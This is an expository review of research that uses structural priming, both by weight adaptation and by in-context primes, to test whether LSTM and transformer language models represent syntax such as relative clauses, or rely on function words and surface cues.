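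One test used sentences such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", which has a reduced relative clause because it omits "who were" before "warned". Readers tend to take "warned" as the main verb and then stumble at "conducted". The LSTM's surprisal over "conducted the midnight" was likewise higher than in the version with "who were". This difference shrank as the LSTM adapted to more of these sentences, while its surprisal on the unambiguous versions did not change significantly.

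The LSTM had therefore learned something about these sentences, but perhaps only that a second verb can follow what looks like a complete clause, and not that "warned about the dangers" modifies "soldiers".

Van Schijndel and Linzen also noted that the LSTM's curve resembled the curve for human readers, but the human curve has since become harder to interpret. In *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading*, Prasad and Linzen (2021) point out that people in such experiments read everything faster as they get used to pressing a key for each word, and speed up most on the sentences they first read slowly. The penalty for reduced relatives would therefore shrink even if readers learned nothing about syntax. With 642 participants, Prasad and Linzen did detect some syntactic learning, but it was very small compared with the effect of practice. Priming by adaptation has a similar problem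 in LSTMs, because surprisal can drop further for sentences that start out more surprising.

### New words or a new structure

Van Schijndel and Linzen designed the other test in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading* to separate the effects of words and structure. They mixed 100 sentences like "The boy threw the dog the ball" into 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and let the LSTM adapt to all 1,100. They then froze its weights and measured its perplexity on two sets of sentences, one with the same content words in the other structure, as in "The boy threw the ball to the dog", and one with the same structure but new content words.

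They tried learning rates from 0.002 to 200. At the best rate, about 2, the results were as follows.

| | Structure of the training sentences | The other structure |
|---|---|---|
| Same content words | (the training sentences) | Perplexity down 94% |
| New content words | Perplexity down 84% | Not tested |

A 94 per cent fall in perplexity lowers surprisal by about 4.1 bits per word, and an 84 per cent fall lowers it by about 2.6. Raising the learning rate from 2 to 20 harmed the result more for new words than for repeated ones. Van Schijndel and Linzen suggest that the network receives the words directly but has to infer the structure from several examples, which becomes harder if it fits each example too closely.

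The 84 per cent improvement can't be due to repeated nouns and verbs, but it may not all be due to the structure. The new sentences also resemble the training sentences in being short and simple and in using "the" before nouns, which is unusual for Wikipedia. The table lacks the comparison needed to rule out these similarities, which is the improvement on new sentences with "to". If those had improved by, say, 80 per cent, the structure could explain little of the 84. The test also can't separate structure from the order of word classes, because the LSTM may have learned only that a second noun phrase can come directly after the first.

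The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the LSTM gave lower probability to the version without "to" before adaptation, which left that version more room to improve. Van Schijndel and Linzen repeated the experiment with the two structures swapped and got very similar results, so the starting probability is not the whole explanation. A better test would still correct for it and compare several structures on new words.

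### Seven types of sentence

In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) built such a test for relative clauses. They wrote templates for seven sentence types, five with a relative clause and two with verbs joined by "and" (coordination).

| Sentence type | Example | Marker words |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country | that |
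| Reduced object relative | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country | none |
| Passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country | that, was, by |
| Reduced passive relative | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country | by |
| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings | that |
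| Coordination matched to object and passive relatives | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country | and |
| Coordination matched to subject relatives | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings | and |

All five relative clauses contain a gap, which comes after "welcomed" in the object relatives and before the verb in the passive and active subject relatives. The coordinated sentences have no gap but use nearly the same content words as the relatives. The words differ slightly because the main verb has to suit its subject. For example, a conspiracy can divide a country, but an employee is more likely to search a building. Keeping the words in the required order also produced some odd coordinated sentences, such as "The equation reviewed the physicists and challenged the method".

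For each type, the networks adapted to 20 sentences and were then tested on 50 others. The two sets shared function words and a few modifiers such as "very", but no nouns or main verbs, so a network could not succeed just because it had adapted to a particular word, such as the noun "conspiracy".

A network could still learn an irrelevant pattern, such as every sentence having nine words or the third word always being "that". To make this less likely, the templates made 40 per cent of the nouns plural, gave half of the noun phrases an adjective, and sometimes added an adverb before or after a verb.

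The test covered 75 of the 125 LSTMs from the agreement study by van Schijndel and colleagues: those trained on 2, 10 or 20 million words. Each network had two layers, with 100 to 1,600 units per layer. All of them had the same vocabulary of 28,438 words, so none covered more of the test words than another.

### From surprisal to the adaptation effect

The basic measurement is how far surprisal falls. If X is the type that a network adapts to and Y is the type in the test, the raw change is

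A(Y | X) = Surp(Y) before adaptation − Surp(Y) after adaptation to X

Surp(Y) is the average surprisal per word over whole sentences. A large A(Y | X) means that adapting to X made sentences of type Y much less surprising, which would suggest that the network represents the two types similarly.

The trouble is that the raw change also depends on how surprising Y was to begin with. Prasad and colleagues found that each additional unit of prior surprisal went with an extra fall of about 0.061. A rare construction could therefore seem closely related to X just because it started high. To remove this influence, they fitted a straight line to all the results:

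A(Y | X) = β₀ + β₁ Surp(Y) + ε

In this equation, Surp(Y) is the surprisal before adaptation, measured as a distance from its overall average. The constant β₀ is the expected fall for a sentence of average surprisal, β₁ is the slope of 0.061, and ε is whatever the line does not predict. Subtracting the part due to prior surprisal gives the adaptation effect:

AE(Y | X) = A(Y | X) − β₁ Surp(Y) = β₀ + ε

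To see what difference this makes, suppose that the average surprisal before adaptation is 8.5 bits per word and the slope is 0.06. A network adapts to object relatives and then reads two other types.

| Test sentences (invented figures) | Before | After | Raw change | Correction | Adaptation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced passive relatives | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.80 | −0.06 × 1.5 | 0.71 |
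| Coordination | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.60 | +0.06 × 1.5 | 0.69 |

The raw change is a third larger for the relative clauses than for coordination. After the correction, the difference is only about 3 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent similarity came from the higher starting point.

The correction depends on the straight line being a good description. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, found that it was not in their own experiments, which were on transformers: the relation was not linear, and the scatter around it was uneven. Their alternative keeps the target sentence T the same and changes the prime:

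log P(T | prime with the same structure) − log P(T | prime with another structure)

T's initial surprisal cancels out, so it needs no correction. Sinclair and colleagues used this measure without updating any weights, but they note that it would also work on two copies of a network adapted to different structures.

To compare networks with different amounts of training, Prasad and colleagues needed one more step. A network that has read 20 million words changes less after 20 sentences than one that has read very little. They therefore divided the adaptation effect within a class of sentences by the effect outside it:

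D = AE(other sentences in the class | a type in the class) / AE(sentences outside the class | the same type)

In the invented example, D for the class of all relative clauses is 0.71 / 0.69, or about 1.03. A value of 1 would mean that adapting to one relative clause helped coordination as much as it helped other relative clauses.

The ratio removes the effect of previous training only if that training shrinks both numbers by the same proportion. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement is unrelated to the class. If g is the improvement on all sentences, perhaps because the network gets used to short sentences from a template, and s is the extra improvement within the class, then D = 1 + s/g. Two networks with the same s will therefore have different ratios if one has a larger g.

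### What primed what

Each of the seven types primed new sentences of its own type more than it primed sentences of the other types with the same content words. Prasad and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure works. Their regression coefficients imply that the extra fall in surprisal per word was 0.51 for object relatives, 0.46 for passive relatives, 0.39 for active subject relatives, 0.34 for reduced object relatives, 0.29 for both kinds of coordination and 0.20 for reduced passive relatives. The three types that contain "that" showed the largest effects, as one would expect if the word itself accounted for part of the priming, although the types also differ in other ways.

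The two kinds of coordination primed each other by 0.35 more than they primed relative clauses. Many sentences of one kind were implausible and those of the other kind were not, so the effect did not depend on similar meanings. But both kinds contain "and", and their word classes come in the same order.

Relative clauses also primed other types of relative clause more than they primed coordination. This result matters most for abstract syntax, because the five types all contain a gap but share no marker word and differ in word order. Prasad and colleagues initially interpreted it to mean that the networks keep track of whether a sentence contains a gap. But the difference was only 0.08, less than a quarter of the difference for coordination.

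They then looked for finer divisions among the four object and passive types. Two sentences match in passivity if both have a passive verb in the relative clause or neither does, and in reduction if both omit "that" or both include it. The table shows how much each match added to the adaptation effect, compared with sentences that matched in neither.

| Match with the adaptation sentences | Test type after adapting to reduced object relatives | Added effect |
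|---|---|---|
| Both, so the same type | Reduced object relative | 0.31 |
| Passivity only | Object relative | 0.14 |
| Reduction only | Reduced passive relative | 0.09 |
| Neither | Passive relative | 0 |

The networks were sensitive to both passivity and reduction, and slightly more to passivity. Prasad and colleagues took this and the earlier results to suggest a hierarchy in which sentences are closest to others of exactly the same type, then to types that match them in passivity or reduction, then to other relative clauses, and furthest from coordination.

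A linguist would group the sentences in much the same way, but so would someone who only counted the changes to the words. "The conspiracy the employee welcomed" becomes "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" by adding one word, whereas turning it into a passive changes the word order and adds "by". Prasad and colleagues cite both the syntax trees and the number of edits to explain why the result makes sense. Since the two agree, the ranking cannot show whether the networks relied on syntax or on surface wording.

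People show a partly similar pattern. In Prasad and Linzen's 2024 experiment, 769 participants read and retyped three prime sentences of one type, then completed a fragment such as "The thief chased". Participants who ever completed a fragment as a reduced passive relative did so most often after primes of that type, less often after full relatives with "who was", and least often after coordination. This experiment didn't rule out lexical cues either, since the primes used the same verb as the fragment and all the relative clauses contained "by".

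That study also makes it harder to infer shared structure from priming. Prasad and Linzen built a simulated parser whose grammar put full and reduced relatives in different categories, yet full relatives still primed reduced ones. Reading a full relative made the parser more likely to abandon its first analysis of the ambiguous verb, and so to end up with a reduced relative. An LSTM doesn't reanalyze sentences this way, but the simulation shows that one structure can prime another without a shared representation.

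### Networks that had read nothing

The adaptation and test sentences shared function words but not content words. To see how much priming the function words could produce on their own, Prasad and colleagues ran the same procedure on LSTMs with no previous training. This untrained baseline learns only from the 20 adaptation sentences, so any later drop in its surprisal on new sentences of the same class must come from something it learned from those 20, such as how often "that" appears.

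An untrained network changes a lot in 20 sentences, so the comparison uses the ratio D. Suppose its adaptation effects are 3.09 for other relative clauses and 3.00 for coordination (again invented). Both are far larger than the 0.71 and 0.69 in the earlier example, but the ratio is the same, 1.03. The trained network's preference for relative clauses would then be no stronger than the one an untrained network develops from 20 sentences.

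Prasad and colleagues made this comparison for relative clauses of exactly the same type, relative clauses that match in whether they are reduced, and relative clauses of any type. The untrained networks had ratios above 1 for all three classes. This was unexpected for relative clauses of any type, which have no marker word in common. The likely reason is that every coordinated sentence contains "and" and none of the relative clauses do, so a network can tell the two groups apart by that word alone.

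The trained networks had higher ratios than the untrained ones for sentences of the same type and for sentences that matched in reduction, but not for relative clauses as a whole. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the similarity among all relative clauses came purely from the presence or absence of particular words. This removes the support for their earlier interpretation that the networks track gaps. They did not report a baseline for passivity, so the passivity result could also come from function words such as "by".

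Even where the trained networks did better, the reason need not be abstract syntax. Training also teaches a network which words are nouns and which are verbs, and how sentences tend to continue after "that". A trained network could therefore recognise a sequence such as noun, "that", noun, verb, verb in entirely new words, and beat the untrained baseline without representing relative clauses. That baseline controls only for what a network can learn about function words from 20 sentences. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020) later tested this alternative explanation with n-gram models and scrambled sentences.

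The equal ratios for all relative clauses also don't establish that trained and untrained networks have learned equally little about gaps, because D depends on the improvement shared by all sentences. The untrained networks also got their result from the word "and", which the trained networks may have used less. A comparison group without "and" would make any effect of the gap much easier to see.

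### More training text and agreement

D fell as training text rose from 2 to 20 million words, meaning that networks trained on more text separated the sentence types less clearly. Prasad and colleagues infer that the networks became less able to track abstract properties and that more text of the same kind is unlikely to help.

A less discouraging explanation is that a network that already predicts relative clauses well has less to learn from 20 more of them, because the size of an update depends on how wrong the predictions were. Its extra improvement on relative clauses could therefore shrink even if its knowledge of them had grown. The ratio would not correct for this, because the earlier training would have reduced the effect within the class more than the effect outside it. Agreement results give this explanation some support, since van Schijndel and colleagues found that accuracy improved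 across all constructions between 2 and 10 million words of training data, while the separation measured by priming went down.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between relative clauses helped the networks with agreement. Object relatives are rare, so a network's training data contains few examples of agreement across them. If the network represented them as similar to other relative clauses, it could apply what it had learned from the more common types. Networks with a higher D for object relatives should then make fewer errors on Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences.

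They found no such relation. For object relatives with "that", the estimated slope was −0.007, with a standard error of 0.098. If two networks differed by 0.1 in D, the 95 per cent interval would allow a difference in accuracy of about 2 percentage points either way. A large benefit is therefore unlikely unless D varies much more than that between networks. Accuracy did vary between networks, with larger ones scoring higher.

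Prasad and colleagues suggest that the similarity may be too weak to help, or that the networks do not use it when they predict a verb. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the priming result is not evidence that the similarity between relative clauses inside these networks helps them with agreement.

### Abstraction that needs a marker word

The abstract of *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019) reports that the networks organise relative clauses hierarchically, "suggesting that the LMs track abstract properties of the sentence". The discussion section concludes more narrowly that LSTMs may be able to track an abstract property only if the sentences that have it also share a visible word.

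The narrower conclusion fits the results much better. The hierarchy comes from comparisons made before the untrained baseline was introduced. Once the baseline is included, there is no evidence that learned syntax underlies the broadest level, which separates all relative clauses from coordination. The remaining evidence is the priming within narrower classes, where the networks learned more from 20 sentences than they could have from the function words alone.

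Even the narrower conclusion may be too strong, because the ratios average over types with and without a marker word. Reduced object relatives have no marker, yet they primed one another more than they primed other types. Prasad and colleagues did not report separately whether this effect exceeded the untrained baseline. If it did, the networks would have learned something about these sentences that doesn't depend on a marker word, though it might be only the unusual order of noun, noun, verb, verb.

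Depending on marker words would not distinguish LSTMs from people. The sentence "The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower" primes passives in people, although it is not a passive itself. For decades, this was a standard argument that people represent abstract syntax. But the sentence contains "by", as passives often do, and the priming disappears when "by" is replaced with "near".

### Priming in transformers

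Recent priming experiments on transformers usually put the prime in the text before the target instead of updating the model's weights. They also show that structure and words are hard to separate. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had language models complete sentences after a prime. The models tended to reuse the prime's structure, more so when the sentences made sense together. Completions that reused the structure also repeated more of the prime's words and meanings.

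Van Schijndel and Linzen predicted, but did not test, that their LSTM should adapt more to more surprising sentences. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, examined this prediction using sentences that mislead the reader at first, including reduced relatives like the one about the soldiers. In six of nine transformers, primes that were more surprising at the point where their structure became clear led to a larger drop in surprisal at the same point in a later sentence. This adaptation happened within the input text, without any change to the weights.

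Ding's main experiments used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted". After processing one, the models were more likely to treat a noun as an object in the next sentence, even when the content words were different. To test whether the string "hunted the deer" was enough to cause this, Ding changed the opening to "While the man was hunted", which keeps the string but means "the deer" cannot be the object. In the median model, only 12 per cent of the effect remained, so most of the priming depended on the structure. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, 45 per cent remained.

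## Controls on the priming test: models without syntax, word overlap and a second language

A trained LSTM may separate types of relative clause better than an untrained one because it has learned some syntax, or only because it has learned which words tend to follow each other and which words are alike. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) tested the second possibility by repeating the relative-clause experiment with two models that, in their view, could not be using sentence structure.

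### An n-gram model and scrambled primes

The simpler of the two was an n-gram model that predicts each word from at most the three words before it. It adapts by adding the new sentences to its counts. Twenty sentences hardly change counts from a large body of text, so Kodner and Gupta trained 20 small models on separate portions of Wikipedia. They used Prasad and colleagues' adaptation sentences, test sentences and analysis code.

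The other control used the trained LSTMs from the original experiment, adapted to the same sentences with their words in random order. "The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country" might become "country by the divided employee the welcomed the conspiracy". The test sentences kept their normal order. Scrambling removes the structure of the adaptation sentences, so any priming in this scrambled-prime control has to come from their words.

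| | n-gram models | LSTMs, scrambled primes |
|---|---|---|
| More priming within a type than across types | Six of seven types | Six of seven types |
| The exception | Passive relatives with "that was" | Coordination matched to subject relatives |
| After adapting to relative clauses | No reliable advantage for relative clauses | Large advantage for relative clauses |
| After adapting to coordination | Advantage for coordination | Advantage for relative clauses, the wrong way round |

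Both models therefore showed the main pattern that Prasad and colleagues had taken to confirm that their measure works. For the n-gram models, one of the six differences was too small to be statistically reliable.

The two models failed on different constructions. For passive relatives with "that was", the n-gram models showed a difference in the wrong direction, while the scrambled LSTMs showed their largest relative difference. Kodner and Gupta infer that short-distance word order and word similarity complement each other and together produce the larger effect in ordinary LSTMs. This is plausible but untested, because they did not build a model with both kinds of information and no syntax.

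### The same ranking without syntax

Prasad and colleagues relied on matches in passivity and reduction (the omission of "that") to argue for a hierarchy of relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta report the following average adaptation effects.

| Match with the adaptation sentences | n-gram models | LSTMs, scrambled primes |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity and reduction | 0.610 | 0.65 |
| Passivity only | 0.594 | 0.53 |
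| Reduction only | 0.575 | not reported |
| Neither | 0.572 | 0.43 |

The n-gram models rank the four cases exactly as the original LSTMs did, with passivity ahead of reduction. A model that processes only four words at a time can therefore produce a ranking that looked like a hierarchy of syntactic types. But in the n-gram models, sentences that match in both features have an effect only 7 per cent larger than sentences that match in neither (0.610 / 0.572), compared with 51 per cent in the scrambled LSTMs (0.65 / 0.43).

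A match in both features added 0.31 to the LSTMs' adaptation effect when the primes were intact and 0.22 when they were scrambled, compared with 0.038 for the n-gram models. A match in passivity alone added 0.14, 0.10 and 0.022 respectively. About 70 per cent of the original LSTM result therefore remained when the adaptation sentences had no structure. The comparison is rough because the figures for intact primes are regression estimates and the others are differences between averages.

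Kodner and Gupta describe the scrambled effect as an order of magnitude larger than the n-gram effect. That description roughly fits the differences between conditions (0.22 against 0.038), but not the averages in the table, which are similar in size.

### Where the information leaks in

Kodner and Gupta propose two cues in the original materials that could distinguish the sentence types without syntax. The first is short word sequences. The pair "that the" often appears in object relatives, such as "the cake that the baker baked", but never in active subject relatives. Prasad and colleagues had added modifiers to vary the word order, but phrases like "that the clever baker" still contain the pair.

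Lexical cues can also affect the test through plausibility. The relative-clause sentences had to make sense, so the nouns and verbs that fill one template tend to be used in similar ways in ordinary text. A trained LSTM can treat similar words similarly, so adapting it to a sentence about a conspiracy may also make a sentence about a rumour less surprising, though the two share no nouns or verbs.

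But plausible word partners can't explain the results for passivity and reduction. The object and passive relatives, full or reduced, all use the same nouns and verbs. They differ in "that", "was" and "by", and scrambling leaves these words in the sentence. After 20 scrambled sentences that each contain "by", a network could give "by" a higher probability everywhere, which would help it predict passive relatives but not object relatives. Function words are therefore the most likely source of the effect that remained after scrambling. Removing the function words from the scrambled primes would test this.

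Calling the scrambled LSTM a model without syntax is also misleading, because it was trained on ordinary English before it adapted to the jumbled sentences, and it was tested on sentences in normal order. If it already had an abstract representation of the passive, a run of scrambled sentences full of "was", "by" and participles might strengthen that representation. Some of the priming from scrambled sentences could then depend on syntax. The result shows that much of the effect doesn't require structure in the primes, though the network itself may still represent structure.

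The n-gram model avoids this problem because it cannot represent a clause. But its effects were consistently smaller than those of the original LSTMs, so it doesn't explain most of the LSTMs' behavior.

### Does the size of the effect matter?

Kodner and Gupta acknowledge that both of their baseline models produced smaller effects than intact priming. They object that Prasad and colleagues counted any reliable difference as a success and never specified how large a difference would have to be to indicate syntax. By that criterion, either baseline's results would have supported the same conclusions.

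Bhattacharya and van Schijndel, in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, took the smaller effects as a defence of the method. They argue that syntactic models produce much larger priming than non-syntactic ones, so the right response is to use suitable baselines and not to give up on priming. In their own study, which used the method on sentences with gaps, they scrambled the words of each priming sentence and treated the resulting adaptation effect as a floor. Only the excess counts:

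effect of order = AE(intact primes) − AE(scrambled primes)

This improves the test because the same network adapts to the same words in both conditions, so the effects of familiar vocabulary and repeated function words can no longer be mistaken for syntactic effects. A difference also has to exceed a measured amount, not just zero.

But the reply leaves the original result in doubt. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel did not apply the subtraction to the relative clauses, and the published figures suggest that little of the effect would remain for passivity (0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04). Calling the LSTM with intact primes the "syntactic" model also assumes what the experiment is meant to test. An LSTM with intact primes can use short word sequences and word similarity together, and Kodner and Gupta think this is why its effect is larger.

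The excess over the floor includes every effect that depends on word order, from the pair "that the" to a full clause. It may also be too large. A trained network assigns a scrambled sentence very low probability, so the sentence causes a large weight update, and part of that update raises the probability of words in positions where they cannot occur. This would worsen the network's predictions for intact sentences and make the floor too low. The excess is therefore probably an upper limit on the contribution of structure.

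Effect sizes are also hard to compare between experiments. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel found adaptation effects of about 1.5 bits with 15 priming sentences, compared with 0.5 to 1 bit in the earlier studies, and concluded that they had used enough priming material. But they trained their five LSTMs on 80 million words, while the earlier studies used at most 20 million, and their sentences were very different, many of them ungrammatical. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that their networks learned more syntax.

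As a further control, Kodner and Gupta recommend using grammatical but meaningless sentences, like those Gulordava and colleagues used for agreement, to weaken the link created by words that plausibly occur together. They also consider removing all shared words, including function words, but this would leave few constructions to study, because English passives normally need "by" to name who did the action and full object relatives need a word like "that".

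### Priming from the preceding sentence

Later work with transformers varied the shared words one kind at a time. Sinclair and colleagues put the prime directly before the target sentence and left the model's weights unchanged. They used the measure already described, which compares a target after a matching prime with the same target after a prime of the other structure, and averaged it over ten primes per target.

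Prime-LM is a collection of about 1.3 million pairs of sentences, each made up of a prime and a target. It covers active and passive sentences, and two ways of describing a transfer, the prepositional version ("A pilot bought a pie for an attorney") and the double-object version ("A pilot bought an attorney a pie"). In the core set, the prime and the target share no nouns or verbs, and none of their content words are associated in meaning. Their function words also differ, so if the prime has "a" and "for", the target has "the" and "to". The only exception is "by", which the passive sentences need.

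Sinclair and colleagues tested eleven transformers, and most showed some priming on the core set. Only the two largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 showed it for all four structures. In GPT-2 large, the smaller of the two, the target was more probable after the matching prime in 60.5 per cent of cases for active sentences, 81.0 per cent for passives, 65.4 per cent for the prepositional version and 72.1 per cent for the double object. The double-object result is the most informative because that structure has no marker word and the prime and target shared no words.

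They then changed one factor at a time and measured the effect in GPT-2 large. In these examples, the prime is active and the target is passive.

| Condition | Prime | Target | Priming compared with the core set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with similar meanings | The chief struck the mayor | A bishop was beaten by a hero | Stronger, though less so for the prepositional version |
| Same nouns | The king smelled the wine | A wine was drunk by a king | Stronger |
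| Same verb | A woman used a computer | The iron was used by the father | Stronger than with the same nouns |
| Same function words | The soldier wanted the pie | The book was carried by the manager | Strongest of all for active and double-object targets |
| Implausible prime | The newspaper grabbed the pot | A key is removed by an attorney | Weaker, and negative for active and prepositional targets |

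Psychologists call the extra priming from a shared word the lexical boost. In people, it comes mainly from repeated content words, especially verbs. GPT-2 large also responded strongly to shared function words, which in active sentences means little more than "the". This makes it more plausible that "that" and "by" caused much of the priming in the relative-clause experiment, although that experiment used LSTMs and a different kind of priming.

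Repetition did not account for the whole priming effect. When the prime and the target were the same sentence, the measure reached 2.5 for active sentences, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for prepositional sentences and 10.1 for double-object sentences. None of the conditions with shared words reached these values.

The implausible primes are nearly the control that Kodner and Gupta had asked for. People still show priming after odd sentences such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk". In GPT-2 large, the effect shrank, and two of the four structures were more probable after a prime with the other structure than after a matching one. This happened because one structure, when used in an implausible prime, raised the probability of any following sentence, whether or not it matched. This model's sensitivity to structure therefore depended partly on whether the prime made sense.

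Another condition tested whether priming depends on repeating the same order of word classes. Sentences in the core set all follow the same few sequences, so a model could copy "determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun" without grouping any words into phrases. Sinclair and colleagues lengthened one noun phrase in the prime, the target or both, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". Priming fell in several cases but remained positive in all. Part of the effect came from the fixed sequences, and the rest is consistent with the model treating "a lady with a red bag" and "a boy" as the same kind of unit.

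Sinclair and colleagues also tested two LSTMs, Gulordava and colleagues' and one from Google, and found no notable priming. They attribute this to the training text, in which the sentences were in random order. Carrying information from one sentence to the next doesn't improve predictions on such text, so training doesn't teach a network to do it. The result therefore doesn't show that LSTMs fail to represent these structures. The well-known LSTMs are unsuitable for this kind of priming, however, so the evidence about them has to come from updating their weights.

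### Which words carry the effect

A single number for a whole sentence hides where the priming occurs. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, divided the measure into one term for each word of the target:

w(i) = log P(word i | matching prime, earlier words) − log P(word i | other prime, earlier words)

The sentence's priming effect is the sum of these terms. The study applied this measure to the prepositional and double-object sentences in Prime-LM, using GPT-2 large and seven larger transformers, but no LSTMs.

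On the core set, only 26 to 38 per cent of the sentences showed priming in both directions. The more a model favoured one version after its matching prime, the less it tended to favour the other after its own. This is partly arithmetical, because "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. If a prepositional prime makes those words more likely, the increase counts as priming for the prepositional target and, by the same amount, against priming for the double-object target. The shared words don't measure the effect of matching structure, yet they can make up about half of the total.

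Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted only the words from "ball" or "boy" onwards. In the chat version of Llama 2, a transformer from Meta, the correlation between the two directions weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The most consistent priming appeared one word later, at "to" in one version of the sentence and at the third "the" in the other. In the core set, the prime never shares a preposition or article with the target, so the models were not copying that word. They seem to have given more probability to prepositions, or to articles, in general at that position.

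When the prime and the target shared nouns, the extra priming occurred only at those nouns. This looks like the reuse of a word in a familiar position rather than a stronger expectation of a structure. A shared verb had a wider effect, because it also raised the probability of the right kind of noun after it (a person in the double-object version, a thing in the prepositional one). Knowledge about a particular verb is hard to separate from knowledge about the structure here, because readers use the verb to predict which objects will follow.

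Jumelet and colleagues then used regression to predict the strength of priming in 30,000 pairs of sentences. Shared words, especially verbs, prepositions and articles, were the strongest predictor, and similarity of meaning had only a weak influence. In people, priming between these two structures does not depend on a shared preposition. As in people, however, priming was stronger when the prime was more surprising and when its verb usually appears in the other structure. A simple tendency to repeat words would not produce this pattern. All the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation, so structure and unmeasured lexical influences could explain some of the rest.

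### Letting the model write the sentence

These experiments give the model a complete target sentence and measure its probability. Pucci and colleagues instead had seven transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters complete sentence openings such as "The student sent the". The prime was a prepositional sentence, a double-object sentence or a sentence of neither kind, and in one condition there was no prime.

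All seven models produced each structure most often after a matching prime, even when the prime and the beginning of the new sentence were unrelated. The strictest baseline is a prime of the other structure, since it also describes a transfer. Relative to that baseline, the prepositional structure increased more in absolute terms, while the rarer double object increased more in proportion to its starting rate. Priming was generally stronger when the new sentence reused a noun from the prime, but reusing a noun also makes the story more coherent, so either the repetition or the coherence could be responsible.

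Pucci and colleagues measured how much more of a prime's wording a completion repeated when it also reused the prime's structure. They used BLEU, which scores shared words and word sequences from 0 to 100. After unrelated primes, completions by Phi-2, one of the models, scored 4.3 when they did not reuse the structure and 6.7 when they did. When the sentences shared a noun, the scores were 5.1 and 10.1.

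Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A completion with the structure of "gave a toy to a man" will usually contain "to", so reusing the structure raises the score even if no content word is repeated. The results fit this explanation, since the increase was stronger for prepositional completions and less consistent for double objects. Pucci and colleagues point out that the association doesn't show whether repeating the words leads to repeating the structure or the reverse. Their argument against plain copying of word-class sequences is that about 70 per cent of the completions were longer and more complex than the prime.

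The results also depend on an automatic classifier that labelled each completion. It agreed with human annotators 86 to 90 per cent of the time for the three models checked. However, most completions had neither structure, and for one model only half of the completions the classifier labelled prepositional were correct. Such errors add noise, but they would create false priming only if they were more common after some primes than after others.

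### Primes in another language

Two languages can express the same structure with almost no words in common, so if a Dutch sentence primes an English one, repeated content words can't be the reason. Bilingual people show such priming, and Frank tested for it in five LSTMs in *Cross-language structural priming in recurrent neural network language models*. He trained them on 225 million words of Dutch and English, with sentences from the two languages in random order.

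The test sentences were like "The wizard guards the king and the princess protects the prince". Readers tend to take "the king and the princess" as the people the wizard guards, and then stumble at "protects". A comma after "king" prevents the mistake. Frank measured how much higher the surprisal of "protects" was without the comma than with it. Then he updated the network's weights on a single prime, as in priming by adaptation, and measured this difference again. After each test, he restored the original weights.

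The difference was an estimated 0.031 larger after a prime with a comma than after one without. Priming between the languages was only 0.002 weaker than priming within one language, so words that belong to only one language, such as "the" and "and", contributed very little to the effect. Frank also excluded targets that were translations of the prime.

The experiment removes nearly all shared words, but it keeps the one cue that distinguishes the two structures, a comma, which is the same symbol in Dutch and English. A network could learn from one prime that a comma before the conjunction goes with a following verb, and apply this in either language. The comma would then act as a marker word, as "that" and "by" may have done in the relative clauses. The vocabulary also had a single entry for any word spelled the same in both languages, even if the meanings differed. An alternation without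 a shared symbol, such as active and passive, would be a better test for these LSTMs.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Bilingual Sentence Processing*, chose languages that are much further apart. They trained a transformer and a recurrent network to translate Chinese into English on 5.2 million sentence pairs. The recurrent network used gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM units but have fewer gates and no separate memory cell. Unlike a standard LSTM language model, it had an attention mechanism over the Chinese sentence.

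The test had 30 sentences for each of four structures. Zhang and colleagues compared each translation with two English sentences, one that had the structure of the Chinese original and one that didn't. Both systems tended to keep the original structure, but the transformer did so more strongly, with an advantage of 25.84 per cent for the prepositional version and 33.33 per cent for active sentences.

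It's doubtful whether this is priming in the same sense. The "target" is a translation of the "prime", so they share a meaning, and training on such pairs would reward a system for keeping close to the original. Zhang and colleagues concede that the repeated meaning may have produced a lexical boost. Their result shows that a recurrent translation system can carry structure from one language to another, but not that an LSTM language model, which never sees sentences paired with their translations, would represent a Chinese and an English passive alike.

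The best-controlled evidence comes from transformers. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) found priming between languages in large multilingual models, but did not control how much of each language the models were trained on. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, therefore trained 16 small transformers from scratch on English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Each model trained on only its first language for 64,000 steps, then on either a mixture of the two or only the second language for another 64,000.

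They compared the two versions of each target by turning their probabilities into shares. For the prepositional version (PO) and the double object (DO), the share after a given prime is

P_N(PO | prime) = P(PO | prime) / [P(PO | prime) + P(DO | prime)]

Priming occurs if this share is higher after a PO prime in the other language than after a DO prime. The English-Dutch model studied in most detail showed no priming before Dutch was added to its training. Priming became stable about 600 steps later, when the model had been trained on 4.9 million tokens of Dutch. This timing is evidence against the possibility that stray Dutch sentences in the earlier training text caused the effect.

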